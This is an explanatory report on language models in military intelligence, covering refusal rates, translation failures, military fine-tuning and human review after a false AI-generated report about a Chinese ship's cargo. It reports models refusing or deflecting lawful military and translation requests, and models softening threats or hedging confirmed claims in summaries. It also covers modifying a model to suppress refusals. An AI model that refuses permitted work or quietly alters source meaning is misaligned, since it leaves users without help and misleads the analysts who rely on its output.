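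Military tuning barely changed how often EdgeRunner 20B refused. The company built it from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions, and the tuned model refused 96.7%. EdgeRunner Medium, built from a model by the French company Mistral, refused only 33.8%. The starting model probably explains much of this difference, but the study has no result for the original Mistral model. Refusals also varied with the reasoning setting. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions with reasoning off and 83.3% with it on.

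Modifying EdgeRunner 20B to suppress refusals raised its answer rate to 69.5% but lowered its score on other military tasks by an average of 2%. Raising the answer rate to 93% lowered that score by about 14%.

### Tests in which refusals were rare

Johns and colleagues recorded refusals from only six models on ARMOR 2025, the multiple-choice test of military rules. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, nine of 519 questions. GPT-5 Mini refused none, but it refused 94.7% of the questions in the EdgeRunner study.

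The questions probably explain most of that gap. Johns and colleagues screened their questions to avoid violence, and a model that picks one of three options doesn't have to supply dangerous information. A buyer who sees a near-zero refusal rate on such a test has learned little about how the model will respond to an open-ended question about explosives.

Some refusals concerned central military rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about weapons control status, the orders that specify when crews may fire. Johns and colleagues suspect that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered these refusals. Qwen refused questions about the law of neutrality, possibly because they touched on borders and sovereignty. The evidence for these explanations is thin. The test counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some of the counted refusals may have been formatting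 errors. The paper also describes DeepSeek R1 as refusing in nine categories, although its table lists only seven refused questions.

For MA-Bench, the planning test, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 write 50 briefs, five for each crisis. A content filter cut off nine of them mid-sentence without explanation. The nine were all five briefs for one crisis and four of the five for another. The model averaged 0.428 with those briefs included and 0.510 without them. No filter cut off a brief by any of the other 19 models.

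One attempt at the brief on the second crisis succeeded, although the model had the same documents and instructions each time. A buyer who tries each task once could therefore miss the problem. Any reader would notice that the model's shortest brief, at 101 words, was incomplete, but a brief that stops just before its last section could pass for a complete one if software copies its text into a template.

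### When the answer is softer than the source

An officer who receives an open refusal knows to ask a person or use another model, but a softened answer gives no such warning. Suppose a speaker in an intercepted call says, "If they hide the patrol again, we'll burn the village." A translation that reads "He warned the villagers of consequences" is grammatical and partly true, but it omits the threat to burn the village. The analyst may then give the call a low priority, and nobody will check the original.

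Good evidence shows that a model can soften offensive language without being asked. Ferrara and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 23,347 sentences from the web, many containing slurs or obscenities, and asked it to paraphrase each one three times. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests. Language experts rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases on a scale from 1 (polite) to 4 (taboo). Sentences originally rated taboo fell by an average of 1.7 levels, and derogatory ones by 0.87.

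Part of that fall could be rating error, because a sentence rated at the top of the scale can only move down. But polite sentences, which could only move up, rose by just 0.16, so rating error is unlikely to explain most of the change. The test used a small model from 2024 and covered insults and profanity, so it doesn't show how current models handle descriptions of killing. Insults can still matter in intelligence, since a slur may reveal which group a speaker intends to attack.

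Summaries can also make a source sound less certain than it is. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes some of this to alignment training, which covers safety training and other tuning to human preferences. In one pattern, the source presents a claim as confirmed and the model changes the verb to "claims" or "suggests". If a patrol confirmed that a bridge was down but the summary reads "the patrol claims the bridge is down", a commander could send a second patrol unnecessarily. In another pattern, the model summarises the document, then adds a correction from its own knowledge. The correction may be out of date, and a reader could mistake it for part of the report.

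### Refusals in translation

Some models refuse to translate violent or offensive text. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of requests to translate social media posts and similar writing. It refused more often when told to keep the profanity, an instruction an intelligence service would want to give.

Whether a content filter blocks a translation can depend on the target language. *MultiSlav* (2025), which tested the older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, reports that a model translated the English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish, but a content filter blocked the Czech version. Such blocks were rare, at 0.55% of GPT-3.5's translations and 0.12% of PaLM-2's, but the test sentences were mostly harmless. Wartime intercepts would mention explosions far more often, so filters might block a larger share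 of them.

A low overall failure rate can hide a large loss on one subject. Suppose 40 of 400 intercepts mention killings, and the software fails to translate a quarter of those and 1% of the rest. It loses about 14 messages, or 3.5% of the total, but ten of them mention killings. Anyone summarizing the translations would therefore be missing a quarter of the intercepts about killings.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by Meta and two universities, describes the same kind of loss in a system that translates posts before searching them for abuse. Posts that Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate never reached the search. Further training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in all 17 languages, and the retrained model produced valid translations of every refused post that people checked. This suggests that a model built for translation is better than a general assistant for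 translating violent intercepts, although nobody seems to have tested this on military messages.

Refusals are also hard for software to count across languages. In the same study, people confirmed only 40% of the refusals that a detector had flagged in a small sample of Levantine Arabic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety filter, reports the opposite error, in which an English keyword search missed a model's refusal in Swahili. The filter's developers also used a second model to reject translations that softened or summarized the original, but in a trial on Amharic it rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations. For languages with little training data, a person who knows the language has to check the translations.

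### Failure or safeguard

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a military model must never refuse a legitimate question, because soldiers may need the answer urgently while in danger. They would keep other safety training, such as training to prevent harassment or the release of personal information. Johns and colleagues agree that refusals can do harm, since they leave a person to continue without help. But Johns and colleagues want models to keep refusing prohibited requests while answering lawful ones.

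The case for keeping some refusals is that soldiers can make unlawful requests, and a human assistant would have a duty to object. If software drafts an unlawful order instead of refusing, one fewer person has a chance to stop it. The EdgeRunner study treats every question as legitimate, so it cannot test this argument or show whether the models that answered the most questions would also help plan an attack on civilians.

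Refusals are only useful as a safeguard if the model can tell lawful requests from unlawful ones. Suppose one violent request in 1,000 is unlawful, and a model refuses 90% of unlawful requests and 30% of lawful ones. It will refuse about 330 lawful requests for each unlawful one it stops. That might be acceptable if each mistaken refusal wastes a minute and each correct one prevents a massacre, but users who are mistakenly refused that often will probably learn to reword their requests or switch to another model.

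A model also rarely has the facts that decide whether an attack is lawful. At Minab, even a model trained to refuse every attack on a school would have had only a label marking the target as military. Refusal training may stop a model from carrying out an openly criminal request, but it cannot replace a lawyer who has current information about the target.

A useful test would pair each lawful request with a similar unlawful one, such as a strike on an ammunition store and the same strike on a clinic. A good model would plan the first, object to the second, and explain which fact made the difference. A buyer should count failures of both kinds, because a model that refuses everything would pass half the test.

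### Government versions

Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for American national security agencies in June 2025. According to the company's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and understand intelligence and defence documents better. Anthropic says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that they can run in top-secret environments.

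The announcement gives no refusal rates, and none seem to be public for the government versions of ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. The announcement also concerns classified material, which a consumer model might avoid because of the secrecy markings even if the contents were harmless. A model could handle such documents well and still decline to discuss explosives.

A buyer should ask the vendor for separate counts of refusals, deflections, blank answers and cut-off answers, measured on the exact version and filter settings it will use. Its staff should then repeat the test with lawful questions from their own work, asking each one several times and in every language they handle. In daily use, the software should compare the number of messages sent for translation with the number returned, and pass any that are missing or cut short to a linguist.

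## Whether fine-tuning on military material fixes the failures

Further training can make a model refuse less often. Armed forces and their suppliers also use it to try to correct other failures, such as misread jargon and outdated facts. The best-documented military model answers questions about American doctrine better after this training, but it still scores below an untuned commercial model. There is little evidence that such training reduces confabulation or helps a model recognise deception.

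### Four ways to adapt a model

Retrieval changes only the prompt, so staff can add or withdraw a document at any time and limit it to readers with the right clearance. The other three methods (continued pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and preference training) change the model's weights by repeating the stages of its original training with military material.

Once a model has learned a fact through fine-tuning, nobody can easily remove it or control who sees it. A model trained on secret reports therefore has to stay on a network cleared for them. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) also warn of "classification by compilation", in which unclassified facts together reveal something secret.

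The table shows what each method required in SALUTE, the defence model that Park and colleagues built from Qwen3-8B. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

| Method | What it changes | Military material needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The prompt | A searchable collection | 3.9 seconds per question instead of 0.4 |
| Continued pretraining | The model | 107 million tokens of text | 4 GPU-hours |
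| Fine-tuning on examples | The model | 255,000 questions and answers | 102 GPU-hours |
| Preference training | The model | 19,000 pairs of answers | 60 GPU-hours |

The training took about 166 GPU-hours, or roughly $830 at an assumed rental price of $5 per GPU-hour. These figures exclude any failed runs and the computing needed to write and check the examples.

For preference training, SALUTE used a common method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair of answers, it lowers this quantity:

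−log σ(β × [G(better) − G(worse)])

G is the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability since this stage began, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β was 0.1. At the start, G is zero for both answers, so the quantity is 0.69. If training makes the better answer 1,000 times as probable and leaves the worse one unchanged, the quantity falls to about 0.41. The formula does not measure whether an answer is true, so if the people who built the pairs had marked confident wrong answers as better, training would have made such answers more likely.

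### How SALUTE scored

Park and colleagues had Qwen3-30B, a larger Alibaba model, write the 255,000 questions and answers. For each passage from a manual or news article, Qwen3-30B either rejected it or chose one of four question types and wrote questions that the passage could answer. Before Qwen3-30B wrote each answer, search software supplied up to three related passages.

The military scores in the table come from Salute-Bench, the researchers' own test. The general score is an average over public tests of knowledge, science, arithmetic and similar skills.

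| Model | Open-ended answers (0–100) | Multiple choice | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting point | 56.0 | 72.0% | 64.0 |
| After continued pretraining | 60.7 | 78.5% | 63.0 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 63.5 | 85.1% | 61.7 |
| After preference training (Salute-LLM) | 64.5 | 86.0% | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own assistant version | 55.2 | 77.3% | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 60.4 | 80.9% | Not reported |
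| Qwen3-30B | 62.8 | 78.1% | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 92.2% | 82.4 |

The rise in the general score from 64.0 to 64.7 is misleading because the researchers did not test the starting model on following instructions. Salute-LLM averaged 63.4 on the five tests both models took, slightly below the starting model. It scored 71.0 on following instructions, compared with 76.3 for Alibaba's assistant version, a gap that could matter to a staff that needs reports in a fixed format.

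Mixing in civilian examples helped even on military questions. When the researchers fine-tuned on military examples alone, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 85.1% to 81.6% and the general average from 61.7 to 56.0.

### What the gains prove

Part of the improvement probably comes from learning how the expected answers are written, since the same process produced the training questions and the test. Park and colleagues generated 8,163 questions about 1,200 passages they had kept out of training, and GPT-5 selected 2,638 open-ended questions from these. They also turned the original questions into multiple-choice ones, and GPT-5 kept 973. Another OpenAI model graded the open-ended answers against reference answers by Qwen3-30B, which had also written the training answers.

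The detailed scores fit this explanation. Salute-LLM beat Alibaba's assistant version by 12.9 points for completeness but by only 6.2 for correctness. A model trained on 255,000 sample answers has learned how much detail a reference answer usually contains. Answering more fully still has some value, because models often omit needed facts.

Style explains less of the multiple-choice result, because the model only has to pick an option. The rise from 77% to 86% is too large to be chance on 973 questions. Two people with defence experience graded answers to 100 of the open-ended questions and gave Salute-LLM 62.8, Qwen3-30B 59.5 and Qwen3-8B 55.4. So Salute-LLM very likely learned some doctrine.

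The fine-tuned model may also have learned some of the test material. Removing the test passages from the training data doesn't remove every copy of the facts in them, because manuals repeat one another's definitions and the news articles came from eight official outlets that often cover the same speech. This overlap is harmless if the model is meant to know public doctrine, but it makes the test a poor guide to how the model would handle a unit's own messages, whose contents may appear nowhere else.

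The comparison is also unfair to retrieval because the researchers left the test passages out of the search index, so a search could never return the passage behind the question. A planner would normally be able to search the relevant manual. The researchers also didn't report a score for Salute-LLM with retrieval, which is probably how a military would use it.

One question is why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thinks a "blemish-free record" harms military effectiveness. Salute-LLM's answer closely matched the reference. Qwen3-8B replied that Lloyd Austin was the defense secretary, and Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer. Both scored lower than Salute-LLM, although abstaining was reasonable for Llama, whose training data ends before Hegseth took office. The researchers designed the training and test questions to be answerable, so Salute-Bench is a weak test of whether a model abstains when it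 should.

GPT-5, without extra military training, beat Salute-LLM by 7.8 points on open-ended questions and 6.2 on multiple choice. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, since it was also used to select which questions to keep. But Salute-LLM beat Qwen3-30B, which is more than three times its size. Fine-tuning therefore looks most useful to a force that has to run a small model on its own hardware. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, employs some of the researchers and paid for most of the work. The researchers do not intend Salute-LLM for real operations.

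### EdgeRunner 20B

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model small enough for a laptop matches GPT-5 on military tasks. EdgeRunner AI, the company behind the refusal study, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, then compared it with GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. In the table, a win or loss means a statistically significant difference.

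| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss | Win | Win |

Several of the ties may only mean that the tests were too small to show a difference. At medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber questions, but there were only 142 questions, so the gap could be due to chance. On the largest test, it made 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at the same setting. The company keeps the underlying scores secret, so readers can't tell whether the models got 60% of the questions right or 95%.

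AI helped produce three of the four tests through a version of the process used to write the training data, though the prompts were different and Army officers checked the tests. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber test from scratch, and EdgeRunner 20B did not win it at any setting.

The paper also gives no military scores for gpt-oss-20b before tuning, so readers can't tell whether the training helped. It does compare the original and tuned models on six general tests at three effort levels. The tuned model did significantly worse in one of the 18 comparisons, on school arithmetic at low effort, but chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 18.

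Poorly chosen settings can do much more damage. In two otherwise identical runs, raising the learning rate tenfold multiplied errors on the combat-arms test by about 4.6. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the model. The company needed more than 40 full training runs to explore such settings. In its refusal study, the company found that the tuning also left refusals almost unchanged.

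Besides working without a network, a local model has no per-use charge. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5 check incoming data every minute would cost about $14,500 a year per user. Their comparison leaves out the cost of local hardware and electricity.

### The Army's TRACLM

The US Army had tried the same approach by 2024. An earlier model had handled jargon poorly during a large Army experiment in 2022, so Ruiz and Sell trained three generations of a model called TRACLM on more than 4,300 unclassified Army documents. The third generation started from Mistral 7B and took 26 hours to train, or about 72 hours including the time to generate its training examples.

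Fine-tuning taught TRACLM some military jargon. When asked about supplies for an armoured brigade, TRACLM correctly treated Class V as ammunition, while Zephyr, a general assistant built from the same Mistral model, called it repair parts.

TRACLM correctly answered 69.9% of 577 questions from Army courses, and Mistral's own assistant version answered 60.8%. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had no Army training, answered 72.9%. The three-point gap between Llama and TRACLM could be chance, but it suggests that a newer general model of similar size had already caught up. TRACLM kept a large lead on some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows another in a military text. It scored 85.6% on that task, and Llama scored 59.5%.

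TRACLM still generated false information, and did so more often as its input approached the 4,096-token limit. Its output also sometimes included statements that OpenAI had created it, because its general training examples contained such statements. Ruiz and Sell told other researchers to verify everything it produced.

### New facts and confabulation

Teaching a model new facts can make it invent false ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the rest, and it confabulated more roughly in proportion to how many it learned. One explanation is that such examples train a model to state things it has no basis for. Stopping training early would limit the confabulation,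 but the model would also learn fewer of the new facts.

Later research suggests two ways this could happen. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews a study in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model taught that the 4th Brigade is in a certain town might then name that town when asked about another brigade. In another study it reviews, models answered unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data were answered. A model will therefore tend to guess if those examples state facts confidently, and should be more likely to abstain if they say that the answer is unknown.

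Most of this research used questions that models answered from memory, and none of it used military facts. It suggests that fine-tuning is safer for teaching a model a task than for teaching it facts such as unit locations. A model can learn to extract the unit, place and time from a report without memorising them, because each training example includes the report.

The SALUTE results partly support Gekhman and colleagues' view that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining. Adding continued pretraining before fine-tuning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 80.3% to 85.1%. But after preference training, the model that had skipped continued pretraining was only 1.4 points behind. Park and colleagues did not count invented facts, so their results can't show whether confabulation rose or fell.

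### Medical models that did not improve

Medicine has a longer record of specialised models, and the results are discouraging. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2% and tied in the rest.

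These results differ from many developers' claims because Jeong and colleagues compared each specialised model directly with the base model it was built from, chose the best prompt for each of the two separately, and allowed for chance. A specialised model can appear better only because its developer wrote the prompt to suit it.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested whether models could work out what a clinical abbreviation meant in context, which is probably the closest civilian equivalent of reading military jargon. Only two of ten medical models improved without worked examples in the prompt, and none improved with three examples, on a score that gives rare meanings as much weight as common ones.

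SALUTE is evidence against applying this result to every field, because its tuned model did much better than the model it started from. But Park and colleagues do not report choosing a separate prompt for each model, and three sample answers might have taught the untuned model the expected style at almost no cost. A buyer should test the untuned model with sample answers before paying for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also may not stop hallucination, since the models in the thrombectomy study kept hallucinating despite training on the same kind of report.

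### Which remedy suits which failure

For most of the failures in this table, the best-supported remedy is something other than fine-tuning on military text.

| Failure | Remedy with the most support | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Fine-tuning, with a glossary or manual in the prompt | Salute-LLM scored 86%, against 77% for Qwen3-8B and 81% with retrieval | Covers public American terms; medical models gained little |
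| Dialect | Training a recogniser on transcribed speech in that dialect | Khaled and colleagues' system led overall but trailed Microsoft's on Lebanese, for which it had little audio | Needs accurate transcripts; results come from the vendor |
| Arithmetic | A calculator or conversion program | Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run programs; SALUTE's training moved its arithmetic score only from 85.7 to 86.4 | The model can still enter the wrong number |
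| Stale facts | Retrieval of a current, dated document | Search raised the scores of 27 of 33 models on Thai law | An outdated document or database misleads the model |
| Overconfidence | Training that rewards abstention, then a calibration check on military data | Moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers on several datasets | No published test on military material |
| Deception | Tracing reports to their origin before the model reads them | Metales and colleagues' filter cut phi4's acceptance of copied lies from 57–67% to 9% | Misses separate sources that agree on a lie |

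Fine-tuning can update facts, as the question about Hegseth suggests, but the model starts to go out of date again as soon as training ends. Unit 8200's model has no public error rate, so it provides no evidence on whether fine-tuning fixes failures on dialect.

### Who can adapt a model

A government with a licence can ask the developer to change the model, and Anthropic did this for its Claude Gov models. A developer can use its full training data and tools to correct a fault, and it can supply new versions. But the government then depends on the company, as the Pentagon found when its dispute with Anthropic forced it to change suppliers.

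If a model's weights are public, anyone can adapt it without asking its developer. SALUTE, EdgeRunner 20B and TRACLM were all built this way. The best-known Chinese case is ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built it from an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue, fewer than half as many examples as SALUTE. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this on people who already had the weights. The researchers claimed good results without explaining how they measured them, and did not say whether the army used the tool.

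Such users have to supply their own training data, tests and updates. SALUTE's data came from open American and British websites, so a rival could collect much of it too. But a model trained on it would learn American doctrine rather than the rival's own. The tests are harder to replace because the US Army keeps its exam questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Another military would have to write and check an equivalent set.

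Large models also need much more hardware. Full training with a standard method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. A trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 gigabytes, or about 90 of the processors that Park and colleagues used, not counting memory for the text. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need far less memory. Ruiz and Sell cite one that can tune a 70-billion-parameter model on consumer-grade graphics processors.

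Someone who stole the weights of a leading commercial model would start with a far stronger system than Qwen3-8B. But the thief might not get the original training data, the developer's tests or the software that runs the model efficiently, and could not ask the developer to fix errors. When the developer released a better version, the thief would have to steal again or keep using the old one. Retrieval could supply an old model with current facts, but its reasoning errors would remain unless the thief retrained it.

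## Checking model output before a report or a strike

Further training, retrieval and conversion software all leave some errors, so people still have to check a model's output before anyone acts on it. In the spring of 2026 the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Officials found the error only after aircraft had taken off.

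### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a report that circulated across the military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* (Hindustan Times), which relays CNN's account, says a special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

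Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. According to tv3.lt's Lithuanian summary of CNN's story, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and one other person said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the interception. One source called the report "entirely false".

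CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Nobody has publicly explained why the model made the mistake. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear which checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners, or whether the analyst knew of the error. It is also unclear what prompted the late review. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake, while other summaries mention only officials.

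The summaries also disagree about how the chatbot got the signals intelligence. Hindustan Times says it drew on government holdings, and The Indian Express says the analyst entered the material. If the chatbot could search secret files, it was probably a government system. If the analyst pasted secret intercepts into a public chatbot, that was also a serious security breach. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so using a government system would not by itself make the answer more reliable.

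Officials seem to have neither confirmed nor denied CNN's report. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and the many later articles about the case repeat its reporting. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. Two House Democrats later cited the ship in a letter asking the White House for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The lawmakers' letters add no new evidence that CNN's report is true.

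### Which check would have caught the error

The right check depends on the cause. Four causes would fit what CNN reported:

| Possible cause | How it could have happened | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The manifest was vague and the model supplied a specific material | Compare the claim with the line in the manifest |
| Misreading | A trade name or customs code resembled that of a sensitive item | Have a specialist read the manifest |
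| False connection | An intercept about another shipment became attached to this ship | Compare ship numbers and dates in both documents |
| Faulty source | The manifest or a public page was wrong | Find a second source, such as port records |

The first chance to catch the error came when the chatbot answered. "Components of a nuclear weapons programme" makes at least three claims: that the ship carried a certain material, that weapons programmes use that material, and that this shipment was meant for such a programme. The manifest might support the first claim and a technical handbook the second, but the third needs evidence about the buyer. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, so a model could get the first two claims right and still be wrong about the third.

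Splitting the conclusion into claims also shows how uncertain it is. If the first of three claims has an 80% chance of being true, and each later claim has an 80% chance if the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. Under Directive 203, an analyst could call each step "likely", but the conclusion only a "roughly even chance".

The second chance came when the analyst used AI to format the report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable. Before chatbots, an analyst had to spend some time with the sources to fill in such a report, so a complete one was weak evidence that someone had read them. A model can fill in the same headings in seconds from a single unsupported sentence, so the format no longer indicates how much work went into the report.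 Readers may still trust it, though. A mandatory source field for each claim would help only if someone opened the sources, because a model can fill in that field too.

An officer with authority to release reports could have asked for the manifest and the intercept before the report left the command. A label stating that AI had identified the cargo would have given later readers a reason to do the same, even if they noticed nothing odd in the prose.

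The last chance to check came while the operation was being planned, and the check made then prevented the boarding. Planners could have made it before launching aircraft, since they can usually follow a cargo ship for a few more hours. The check's success is poor evidence of a reliable safeguard, because CNN's account does not show that any rule required it.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

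In the best-known security experiment on automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected whether they took the advice.

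The participants were members of the public who faced no real consequences, so the experiment does not give an error rate for trained analysts. But it suggests that a short introductory course could make staff trust the system more, unless the course also shows them the system's mistakes.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the harm more directly in an older experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered, while those with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted it. An analyst comparing a summary with ambiguous intercepts has a harder job than a student reading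 a gauge.

In a follow-up experiment by the same group, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), pairs were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice from the aid and to miss events it had not flagged. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but did not help them notice what the aid had missed. A warning to "be careful with AI" will therefore probably not help people notice what a model's summary has left out. In a third experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions.

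Recent research on chatbots suggests the same. Defense One (2026) reports a Wharton study in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results, and sometimes relied on an answer they knew to be wrong. It also describes a Princeton paper that found a chatbot's tendency to agree with users gave them false confidence. Neither study, as Defense One describes it, tested intelligence staff. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts, who are used to such tools, may check them less. That is plausible, but it is the opinion of unnamed officials, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that the effect of knowing about AI is more complicated.

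Analysts can also reject model output that is correct. Kane and Chaudhry argue that people stop using a system when nobody can tell them how it fails. An analyst who ignores a correct warning that a target has become a school does as much harm as one who accepts a false label.

### Review under time pressure

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and a British inquiry found that the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A few days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. A person had to approve firing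 on the Tornado, but with so little time and no independent information, that approval added little protection.

Target nominations usually allow more time, but a staff can use up that time by processing more nominations. In its 2024 investigation of Lavender, the Israeli program for identifying suspected militants, +972 Magazine quoted an anonymous officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army said its analysts must examine each target independently. Lavender was not a language model, but a reviewer with 20 seconds could not examine the evidence behind a nomination, whatever software had produced it.

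Intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly. One source said it lets people reach a bad idea faster.

### What review catches at 1,000 nominations a day

If a share e of N nominations is wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, the number of wrong nominations that get through is

N × e × (1 − c)

If 1% of 1,000 daily nominations are wrong, there are ten errors a day. Reviewers who catch 90% of them miss one, and reviewers who catch half miss five.

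| Wrong nominations among 1,000 | Left if reviewers catch 90% | Left if they catch 70% | Left if they catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.1%) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 (1%) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 50 (5%) | 5 | 15 | 25 |

Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, and a book that puts the fastest pace of Maven-supported targeting at 5,000 targets in one day. At that peak pace, if 1% of target nominations were wrong and reviewers caught half of the errors, 25 wrong nominations would get through each day. Both rates are invented for illustration, since no military has published either figure.

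Reviewers probably become less effective as errors become rarer, so a better model's remaining errors could be harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a target file is a different task, but a reviewer who approves 99 good files in a row has a similar reason to expect the next one to be good.

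If a model makes ten errors a day and two independent reviewers each catch half, an average of 2.5 errors a day will remain. If the second reviewer tends to accept whatever the first has approved, the number stays close to the five that the first reviewer missed.

Careful review also takes many people. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 nominations need about 333 hours of work, or 42 people each working an eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds each, one person could do it in under six hours. People who can review carefully are scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts, according to The Decoder. In a letter that cites an inspector general's evaluation of the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm, Crow and Warren describe people leaving their positions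 across the department. If only ten qualified reviewers are available, they can give 20 minutes each to about 240 nominations a day. A commander then has to nominate fewer targets or knowingly accept weaker review.

### Giving each claim a source

The procedure begins with the analyst, who splits the model's answer into single claims and links each one to the passage that supports it. Someone then has to open that passage and confirm that it supports the claim. For the Chinese ship, the record might have looked like this:

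| Claim | Evidence required | Question for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| The ship carries the material | The line in the manifest, in the original language | Does the line name this material or only something similar? |
| Weapons programmes use it | A technical reference or a specialist's opinion | What else is it used for? |
| This shipment is meant for such a programme | An intercept or record that names the buyer | Does it concern this ship and this voyage? |

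If the analyst can't find a source for a claim, the report should omit it or label it as the model's inference. The analyst should also skim the sources for doubts and other explanations that the model left out.

### A reviewer who has not seen the answer

For important claims, a second analyst should get the original documents and an open question, such as "What is this cargo, and how sure are you?" Asking whether the cargo is nuclear equipment would suggest the conclusion, even if the analyst hasn't seen the model's report. The analyst should write down an answer before seeing the model's. If the two answers differ, a specialist should go back to the evidence to resolve the disagreement.

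This takes longer than reading a finished report, so a staff cannot do it for everything. It also does not help when the documents themselves are wrong, as at Minab, so the reviewer needs the right to ask for new evidence.

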